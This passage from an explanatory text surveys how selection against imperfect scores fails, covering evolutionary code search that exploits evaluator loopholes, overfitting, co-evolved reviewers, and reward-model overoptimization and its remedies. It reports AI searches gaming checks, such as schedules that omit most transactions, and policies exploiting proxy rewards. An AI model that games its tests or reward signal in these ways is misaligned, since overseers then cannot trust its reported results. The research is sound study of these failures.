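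The exploits damaged the final result less than the takeover argument would lead us to expect. Without the check, the stronger model still found a valid packing of 2.63599, equal to the best result with the check. Perhaps the 30% of parents from outside the top fifth kept enough valid programs in the search. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each setup only twice, on one problem, so the exploits could do more damage in other runs or on other problems.

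An impossible score is also easy to notice. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Programs had to arrange three sets of 100 transactions so that each set finished as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but it didn't check that all of them appeared. The table shows the best program from each of three search methods.

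| Search method | Score | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

The only complete schedule had the lowest score. AdaEvolve's score was more than four times any earlier result, which is high enough to raise suspicion. OpenEvolve's was 13% higher than EvoX's, which a researcher could easily mistake for a real improvement.

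### Overfitting and luck

A score can mislead even if the evaluator has no loophole. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected 121 runs from four systems. Some of the tasks came from programming contests that have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which decide the real result. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of the contest problems that the paper checked against private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

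When scores are noisy, selection can also favour candidates that scored well by chance. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied searches for scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer a question. The searches scored each scaffold on competition mathematics, with only three attempts at the questions. Gideoni and colleagues re-tested the winners ten times on the same questions and found that their accuracy was lower than during the search. On new questions, all of the winners did worse than a scaffold that asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

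More testing reduces this noise. Gideoni and colleagues scored all scaffolds roughly, then re-tested the top 20% more carefully. The estimated cost was about half that of testing every scaffold carefully, and they found one about as good as the vote over ten answers.

### A protein predictor outside its range

Checking a mathematical construction may take less than a second, but testing a battery-charging method on a physical cell takes about four days, even for an early estimate of the battery's life. When tests are this slow, researchers often train a predictor on a small number of real measurements and use its predictions as the score.

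Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, illustrate the danger with green fluorescent protein, which glows under suitable light. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein, froze it and used it to guide a search through more distant ones. As the search moved away from the training examples, the selected variants' predicted fluorescence rose to about 5.6, while the measured value fell to about 2.9. The predictor had learned a relation that held near the natural protein, and selection favoured variants for which that relation was wrong.

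Refitting the predictor, as breeders do, helps only to the extent that the new data are informative. Here they are scarce, and they come from whatever the search has chosen to measure. Liu and colleagues therefore built a system, also called Janus, that evolves the evaluators together with the programs. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several evaluators. Each is a small program with equations and conditions that reflect the science involved. Janus fits their adjustable numbers to the real measurements so far.
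2. Janus ranks the evaluators mainly by how well they pick out the best of the programs it has already measured. Their average error matters less.
3. The language model rewrites measured programs into new candidates. The evaluators with the best record on similar programs score each candidate, which then waits in a pool.
4. At intervals, Janus picks a waiting candidate for a real measurement. It favours high predicted scores, but also gives weight to uncertain predictions and unfamiliar code.
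5. Janus discards the prediction and makes the measurement. Only a program that passes this real test can become a parent.
6. The result raises or lowers the weight of the evaluators that had favoured the candidate. After several results, Janus refits the evaluators and re-scores the waiting candidates. From time to time, the language model also writes new evaluators.

Janus occasionally measures a candidate that no evaluator has ranked, in case they are all wrong about some kind of program.

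An inflated prediction can waste a measurement, but it cannot let a poor program produce descendants. In Vesper without its check, inflated scores wasted measurements and also let poor programs produce descendants.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that measured its candidates directly. The table shows how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the direct search's final improvement.

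| Task | Direct search | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving was 59.1%. This comparison shows the benefit of Janus's predictions over having none. To see what evolving the evaluators adds, Liu and colleagues turned it off in two tasks. The final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% for network queues and from 656% to 430% for wavelengths of light. They ran each method only three times per task, and the results for the wavelength task varied widely.

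A conventional statistical predictor, which rated programs by the similarity of their code, did worse than the direct search on four of the five tasks. A search can therefore do worse with a poor predictor than with none, even if the final decision is based on real measurements.

The "real" evaluations in these tests were computer simulations. Janus protects the search from errors in its predictors, but a program that exploited an error in the simulation would still be admitted as a parent.

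### What a changing evaluator costs

Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no simulation or measurement that can supply a score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), describes a system that evolves paper-writing agents together with the agents that review their papers. Each agent is a language model plus the code that directs it, and the search rewrites the code.

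The system divides the search into epochs. During an epoch, one reviewer stays frozen and judges all the new papers, so the writers face a fixed score. Meanwhile, the search produces rival reviewers and tests them on papers whose correct decision (accept or reject) is known. At the end of the epoch, the best rival replaces the frozen reviewer if it does better on this test. The system then erases all the writers' records that depended on the old reviewer.

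A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the resulting writer, compared with 21.8% of those by a writer that had evolved under a frozen reviewer at a similar search cost. No human reviewed the papers. One of the four reviewers came from the new system itself, but without it the acceptance rates would still be 42% and 26%.

Because the evaluator changes, scores from different epochs are not comparable. If a writer's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 40%, the writer may have become worse or the reviewer stricter. The system can therefore pick a best writer only within each epoch. To compare winners from different epochs, Iacob and colleagues rescored them with a fixed set of outside judges. Reviewers and coding agents can still be compared across epochs, because all reviewers are tested on the same labelled papers and all coding agents on a fixed set of tests.

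Erasing records costs evaluations, because the new reviewer has to judge old papers again. Iacob and colleagues limit this cost by replacing reviewers less and less often. If the number of evaluations so far grows by a factor ρ between replacements, a search with B evaluations needs at most

ρB / (ρ − 1)

re-evaluations. With ρ = 2 and 1,000 evaluations, that is at most 2,000, whereas re-scoring everything after each evaluation would take about 500,000. The system also waits to re-score an old agent until the search returns to it. Skipping the erasure would save this effort, but when Iacob and colleagues tried that, the ranking of the agents hardly changed after a replacement. The old reviewer's judgements continued to decide which agents the search preferred.

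The labelled papers still give the reviewers a fixed score, and a reviewer can do well on them and have other faults. One reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for also rejecting the AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate on the labelled papers. Nobody had established that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, so this correction could also make reviewers too strict.

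### Sameness without selection

Selection is one reason candidates grow alike, but a language model can also produce much the same program again and again. To separate the two causes, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection. They asked a language model to change a small program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program without scoring it.

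The programs steer a simple robot around a grid. Gurkan and colleagues counted both the different programs and the different structures, where a structure is a program without details such as the direction of a turn. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right" are different programs with the same structure.

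They ran 150 chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, so over 93% of its rewrites returned to an earlier structure. For comparison, they ran a classical form of mutation that replaces a random part of the program with random code. The table shows the average results for this method and for four of the requests to the language model.

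| How the program changed | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Classical mutation | about 270 | 143 |
| Request for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Request for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Request for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Request for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Some of the difference in structures is probably due to the size of the changes, since several of these requests ask for small changes and classical mutation can replace a large part of the program. But small changes need not lead back to the same program, and 71% of the chains produced fewer than 100 different programs. In one chain, the model switched between two programs for most of the 300 steps.

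The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. In this comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and request. Their small programming language may also exaggerate the repetition. Two programs with the same structure can also behave quite differently.

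A biased generator can make a population nearly uniform. Suppose each program has either a common structure or an unusual one, and both score equally well. At each step, the language model turns an unusual structure into the common one with probability 20%, and a common structure into the unusual one with probability 1%. In the long run, the share of unusual structures settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. Selection on the score alone would have kept the original proportions, and genetic drift has no effect because the calculation assumes an infinitely large population.

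Uniformity can therefore come from the generator as well as from selection. In this example, weaker selection would not restore variety, and a programmer would have to change the request or the model. Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing a request in a chain without selection before using it in a search, because requests that sound alike can produce very different amounts of variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. The cheaper model's ideas were generally worse, but they added variety.

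Repetition is also common when selection is present. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, about 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines that the search had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 iterations, but the final best program was typically only four to six rewrites away from the starting program, so most of the work went into branches that did not lead to that program. These runs cannot show how much of the repetition came from the models and how much from selection.

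### What the total score hides

Variety also matters because the highest scorer may not be the best parent. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took four groups of evolved agents and let each agent produce three modified versions. The highest-scoring agent's versions did not have the largest average improvement in any of the groups. This is partly expected, because a high scorer has less room to improve and its score is more likely to include some luck.

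They also compared 16 evolved agents with the ones they had started from, giving each agent eight attempts at every task. Each evolved agent solved some tasks that its original had never solved, but failed every attempt at others that its original had solved at least once. One agent solved 13 new tasks and stopped solving 10 old ones, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points.

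An agent can fail a task by chance even if it has not lost the ability to solve it. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, one would solve the task and the other would fail about half of the time. Still, a search that keeps only the agent with the best total can discard one that solves different tasks, and the total would not show this.

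### Many runs or long runs

A fixed budget can go to one long search or to many shorter ones. Oved and colleagues ran three search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs, or seeds, of 200 iterations each. From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of seeds and iterations. The table shows the results for one task, planning cheap data transfers, with 200 iterations per seed. Higher scores are better.

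| Search method | One seed | Forty seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX looks worst with one seed per method and best with forty. This can happen when a method usually does poorly but sometimes does very well. Suppose method A always reaches 1.5, while method B reaches 1.8 in one run out of ten and 1.1 in the others. B's expected best score is 1.17 with one run, 1.53 with nine (just above A's), and 1.79 with forty.

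The result for forty seeds comes from one set of forty runs, so a few lucky runs can decide it. But a ranking from one seed ignores what a user would gain by repeating the search and keeping the best result. A fair comparison of methods must therefore state the budget and how each method uses it.

The best division of the budget also varied. When the task was to schedule work for language-model servers and the budget was about 800 new programs, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. On the same task, EvoX gained nothing after 60 iterations, even with ten times the budget. Oved and colleagues found no way to predict the best division without running the experiments.

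Running more seeds also makes the search more likely to find a flaw in the evaluator. Only two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds produced schedules that left out 99 of every 100 transactions. A single run would have had a 5% chance of producing such a schedule, but taking the highest-scoring result from all forty was certain to select one.

A programmer can also use more computation on each candidate, which worked better on a circle-packing problem than generating more candidates. With the same model and the same limit on total text processed, OpenEvolve produced about 1,500 packings with a best score of 2.541, while Vesper produced about 450 and reached 2.636. Vesper's language model can run its program, read the errors and correct them before submitting it, whereas OpenEvolve's has to answer in one go. At equal cost in dollars, OpenEvolve with a cheaper model produced more than 4,200 candidates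 but reached only 2.502.

### How much the evolution adds

Gideoni and colleagues asked whether evolutionary search is worth its complexity. Their simplest alternative samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. Another generates programs in batches and gives the model a random subset of the earlier programs that ran without errors. It selects by score only at the end, when it keeps the best program found.

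With a budget of 20 dollars per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the batch method did so on six. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The batch method also did at least as well as AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions.

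If a search does this well without choosing parents by score, repeated selection must have added little at these budgets. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and larger budgets could change the result. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve's published solution has 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

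The instructions to the model can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints about circle packing, but in only one of three when the prompt gave a plain description of the problem. When one system outperforms another, the reason may therefore be a better prompt rather than a better search method.

How a person sets up the problem also limits what any search can find. One of the nine problems asks for the smallest upper bound on a certain quantity. The best earlier result was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

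## Choosing language-model answers with a learned reward model

In program evolution, the user writes the evaluator, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a summary keeps the important points. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model can score any number of new answers with little compute, which makes very strong selection possible. Researchers have measured how far that selection can go before the answers get worse.

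### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word. The standard training method turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if its score is higher by 1, and an 88% chance if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

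The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is a single round of selection, which can be very strong, and it leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning consists of many weak rounds. In each round, the model writes a batch of answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely in the next batch.

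In both cases the errors are repeatable, since a reward model that overrates a long answer will overrate it every time.

### KL divergence

To compare weak and strong selection, researchers measure how far the distribution of answers has moved. If Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) the new one, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

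For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that a given answer beats. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To win, an answer must beat the n − 1 others, which makes an answer at u appear n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). That last average is −1/n, so

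KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1,000 the formula gives about 5.9 nats, and the winner comes from the top 0.1% of answers 63% of the time. Except when n is small, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers. The formula assumes that no two answers are identical. Because language models do repeat answers, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treat the formula as an upper bound.

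### A large model in place of people

Finding out when selection on a reward model starts to do harm would require people to judge huge numbers of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked the gold model's score for the selected answers.

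The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score well:

best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the growing loss, and their values depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. Their one real forecast was for best-of-n, where they chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

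The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd

Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, with gold scores in standard deviations above the unselected average.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
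|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Ten answers give 72% of the maximum gain, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only a little of it. The gold score would return to zero at d = 5, but that takes about 200 billion answers, far too many to generate in practice.

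Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, its peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a divergence of 55 nats. If β were 0.15 instead, the peak would be at 403 nats. Small errors in estimating α and β from the early part of a run can therefore put the predicted peak far from the actual one.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods need different divergence limits. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score rather than divergence, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold score.

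### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be used for more selection before the answers got worse. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did hardly better than chance.

A language model with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers before selection than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

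Proxy scores don't help in choosing between reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers. The standard reward model scored its own selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the standard model's selections lowest.

### Why simple noise cannot cause the fall

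If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with mean zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score c would be

c × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

This is a rising straight line, and its slope is one half when the variances are equal, as in the earlier one-round calculation. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same result holds if the noise is small and bounded instead of bell-shaped.

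Since the gold score did fall, something else must have been wrong with the proxies. Gao and colleagues think the main problem was that selection reached answers outside the range the training data covered, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may score answers higher the longer they get, without limit, and selection then picks answers that are far too long. On this reading, α already includes the loss from ordinary noise, and β reflects the failure outside the range of the training data.

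### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If people have made M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The mathematical model is a large pool of possible answers. Their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers is relevant to each prompt. The proof gives two separate upper limits on the gain.

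The first bound comes from the divergence. A policy that ignores the rewards gains nothing on average. By a standard inequality, the average gain of a policy K nats away from it is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. Even a selector who knew the exact reward of every compared answer could only pick the best of the about 2pM relevant ones. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The exact ceiling in the proof is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

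Both ceilings apply, so the lower one limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues also show that a selector can get close to this limit. The selector takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all of these answers. For any prompt, it then chooses the highest-ranked relevant answer within the KL budget. It selects among far fewer answers than 2M, but the logarithm of √(2M) is still half that of 2M, so for large M and K the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The gain grows at the same rate when the comparisons are noisy.

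Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Selecting less than this leaves some of the available gain unused, while selecting more brings no further gain that the data can support and risks the policy exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means sampling ten times as many answers.

The rule is harder to use as an absolute limit, because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, the rule would give a budget of 8.0 nats, or about 8,200 answers per prompt, if p were 1%, but only about 820 answers if p were 0.1%.

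### Testing the square root of the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data shrinks quickly, since √(log M) increases by only 40% as M grows from 600 to 300,000.

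The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. Plain log M explained 0.990 of the variation, and the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant. When simulated noise made about a third of the comparisons wrong, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root fitted the two larger proxies better, by a clearer margin.

Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the results mix the effects of more comparisons and more varied ones. The law held just as well when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers, but they did not train a policy.

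The theory describes the best attainable gain, which levels off when the data run out. It does not predict when further selection will make the results worse.

### The tail of the error

One explanation of the fall depends on how often the score contains an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the score as the goal plus an independent error and examine what happens to the goal as the cut-off rises.

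For example, if half of the candidates are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0, then a good candidate needs an error of at least 9 to pass a cut-off of 10, and a bad one needs at least 10. The table shows a good candidate's chance of passing divided by a bad one's.

| Distribution of the error | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 7 | 110 | 14,800 |
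| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If errors follow a bell curve, each step up in size makes them rarer by a larger factor, so the good candidate's advantage keeps growing as the cut-off rises. If they follow an exponential distribution, that factor is the same at each step, so the advantage stays constant and further selection achieves nothing. A power law produces extreme errors far more often. If the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally common, so being good hardly matters. The survivors' average goal value falls from 0.85 at a cut-off of 2 to 0.57 at 10, and it approaches the unselected pool's 0.5 as the cut-off rises further.

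El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for a goal with limited range and an error of this last kind. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can already be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal can also take extreme values, selection has to be much stricter before it does harm. In one of their examples, the error still had the thicker tail, but selection became harmful only when it kept fewer than about one in four million candidates.

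In these examples, independent errors at worst return the average goal value to what it would be without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this average can fall without limit if bad candidates are more prone to extreme errors than good ones, even though the error averages zero for every kind of candidate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where error and goal are related.

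Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tested whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a language model, and also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. The best string from the search was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the original model and gain almost no reward.

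Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the gold score to fall in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tails are light and the error is independent of an unbounded true value, stronger selection keeps helping. The more likely cause is that the error was not independent of the true value. A proxy that overrates length, for example, makes its largest errors on answers that are too long to be good.

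### Running into a wall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give an explanation that doesn't require unusual errors. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Any reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

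Suppose training can change two quantities, x and y, starting from zero. The proxy is x + y and the true reward is 3y − x. Physical limits cap y at 1 and x at 4. Training first raises both quantities equally, and at x = y = 1 the proxy and the true reward are both 2. Since y can't rise further, training then raises only x. At x = 4, the proxy has reached 5 but the true reward has fallen to −1.

In the earlier example with u and w, the harm came from a penalty that grew with the square of w. Here both rewards are linear everywhere, and the fall happens because the wall blocks the movement that had been increasing both.

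Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial worlds, true rewards and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. This figure depends on how they drew the proxies, some of which were very close to the true reward, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. Still, the fall was common but not inevitable, and it was less likely when the angle between the true reward and the proxy was smaller.

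The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Each time training turns at a wall, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. A developer who can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward should stop once this rate, divided by the largest possible rate, falls below the sine of that limit. In the example, the rate falls at the wall from 1.41, the largest possible, to 1, which gives a ratio of 0.71. The angle is 63°, whose sine is 0.89, so the rule stops training there. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40° would continue, because the sine of 40° is 0.64.

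With a correct limit on the angle, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. This happened because the rule has to guard against every possible true reward within the angle, even though most of them would have kept rising. For a language model, computing the distances would be difficult, and nobody knows the angle.

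### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly may not get too high a score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. A larger model again supplied the comparisons. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree on about that share. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

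In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall when answers were selected by the lowest score or with the disagreement penalty, with or without the reversed labels. It did fall with the plain average when labels were noisy, because one very wrong score can still pull up an average. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

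Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with reward models trained on human preferences. Models that differed only in their random seeds were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two models that had also been pretrained separately (pretraining is the early stage of learning from general text) gave their highest scores to different answers among the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models outperformed ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and both outperformed single models.

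None of the ensembles removed the problem. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble scored these flawed outputs too highly.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the models' independent errors cancel out, but their average error converges to the bias they share. If half of the error variance is shared and half is each model's own, averaging five models reduces the total from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5.

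The two experiments' results probably differ because of their labels. Coste and colleagues reversed comparisons at random, which favoured no particular kind of answer. Human preferences can be consistently biased, for example towards a certain format, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same bias. Ensembles are therefore useful against errors that arise by chance in training, but much less useful against a bias in the data.

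### Paying for distance

The most common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The policy then moves away from that point only where the score rises enough to offset the penalty.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the answers at a given distance. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the policy stop sooner. It did raise the proxy score at each distance, so a developer watching that score would have seen an improvement that the gold score did not show. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

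Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also reduced performance considerably. With an ensemble that used the lowest score or penalised disagreement, a KL penalty one twentieth as large prevented overoptimisation with almost no loss of performance. Reinforcement learning against such an ensemble still overoptimised without any KL penalty.

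A penalty on divergence from the original policy can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could produce such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behave like the original. This raises the average score by at least about 1 whatever t is, while the divergence falls from about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 to about 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can in this way reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, while being no more useful than the original. They point out that capping the reward would prevent this. The reward models they measured don't seem to have such tails, but later ones might.

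### New comparisons along the way

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model, as breeders refit their predictions. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages with a new reward model for each. The gold score rises by

β · d · log k

In the example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 1.5 to 3.5. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. Even under these assumptions, refitting does not recover the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α.

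Checking only some answers takes less work. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* borrows the term "rent" from economics for the part of the proxy score that the gold score does not support. It finds that frequent audits reduce this rent when the gold model checks answers and a fine follows. Outside an experiment, the auditor would have to be a person or some other expensive judge.

### A gold model is not a person

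The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments which trace the rise and fall use a model as the final judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Human judges can pick an answer that only looks right, and a reward model can learn to favor such answers. A gold model that has learned the same preference would also score them highly.

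The gold model and the proxies in these experiments were also built on the same family of language models, so any faults they share would not appear as a gap between their scores. The true damage could therefore be larger than the curves show, or begin earlier.

In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, selection by a small proxy produced "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it produced a solemn description of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

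*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance because they cannot write down the true goal. The successful forecast up to n = 60,000 is consistent with this, because Gao and colleagues could measure the gold score at any time. A developer without a gold model can ask people to compare answers from successive stages of training and stop when they no longer prefer the later ones. This would detect the peak only after training had passed it, and would miss any decline that the judges could not see.

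## Training on answers that can be checked

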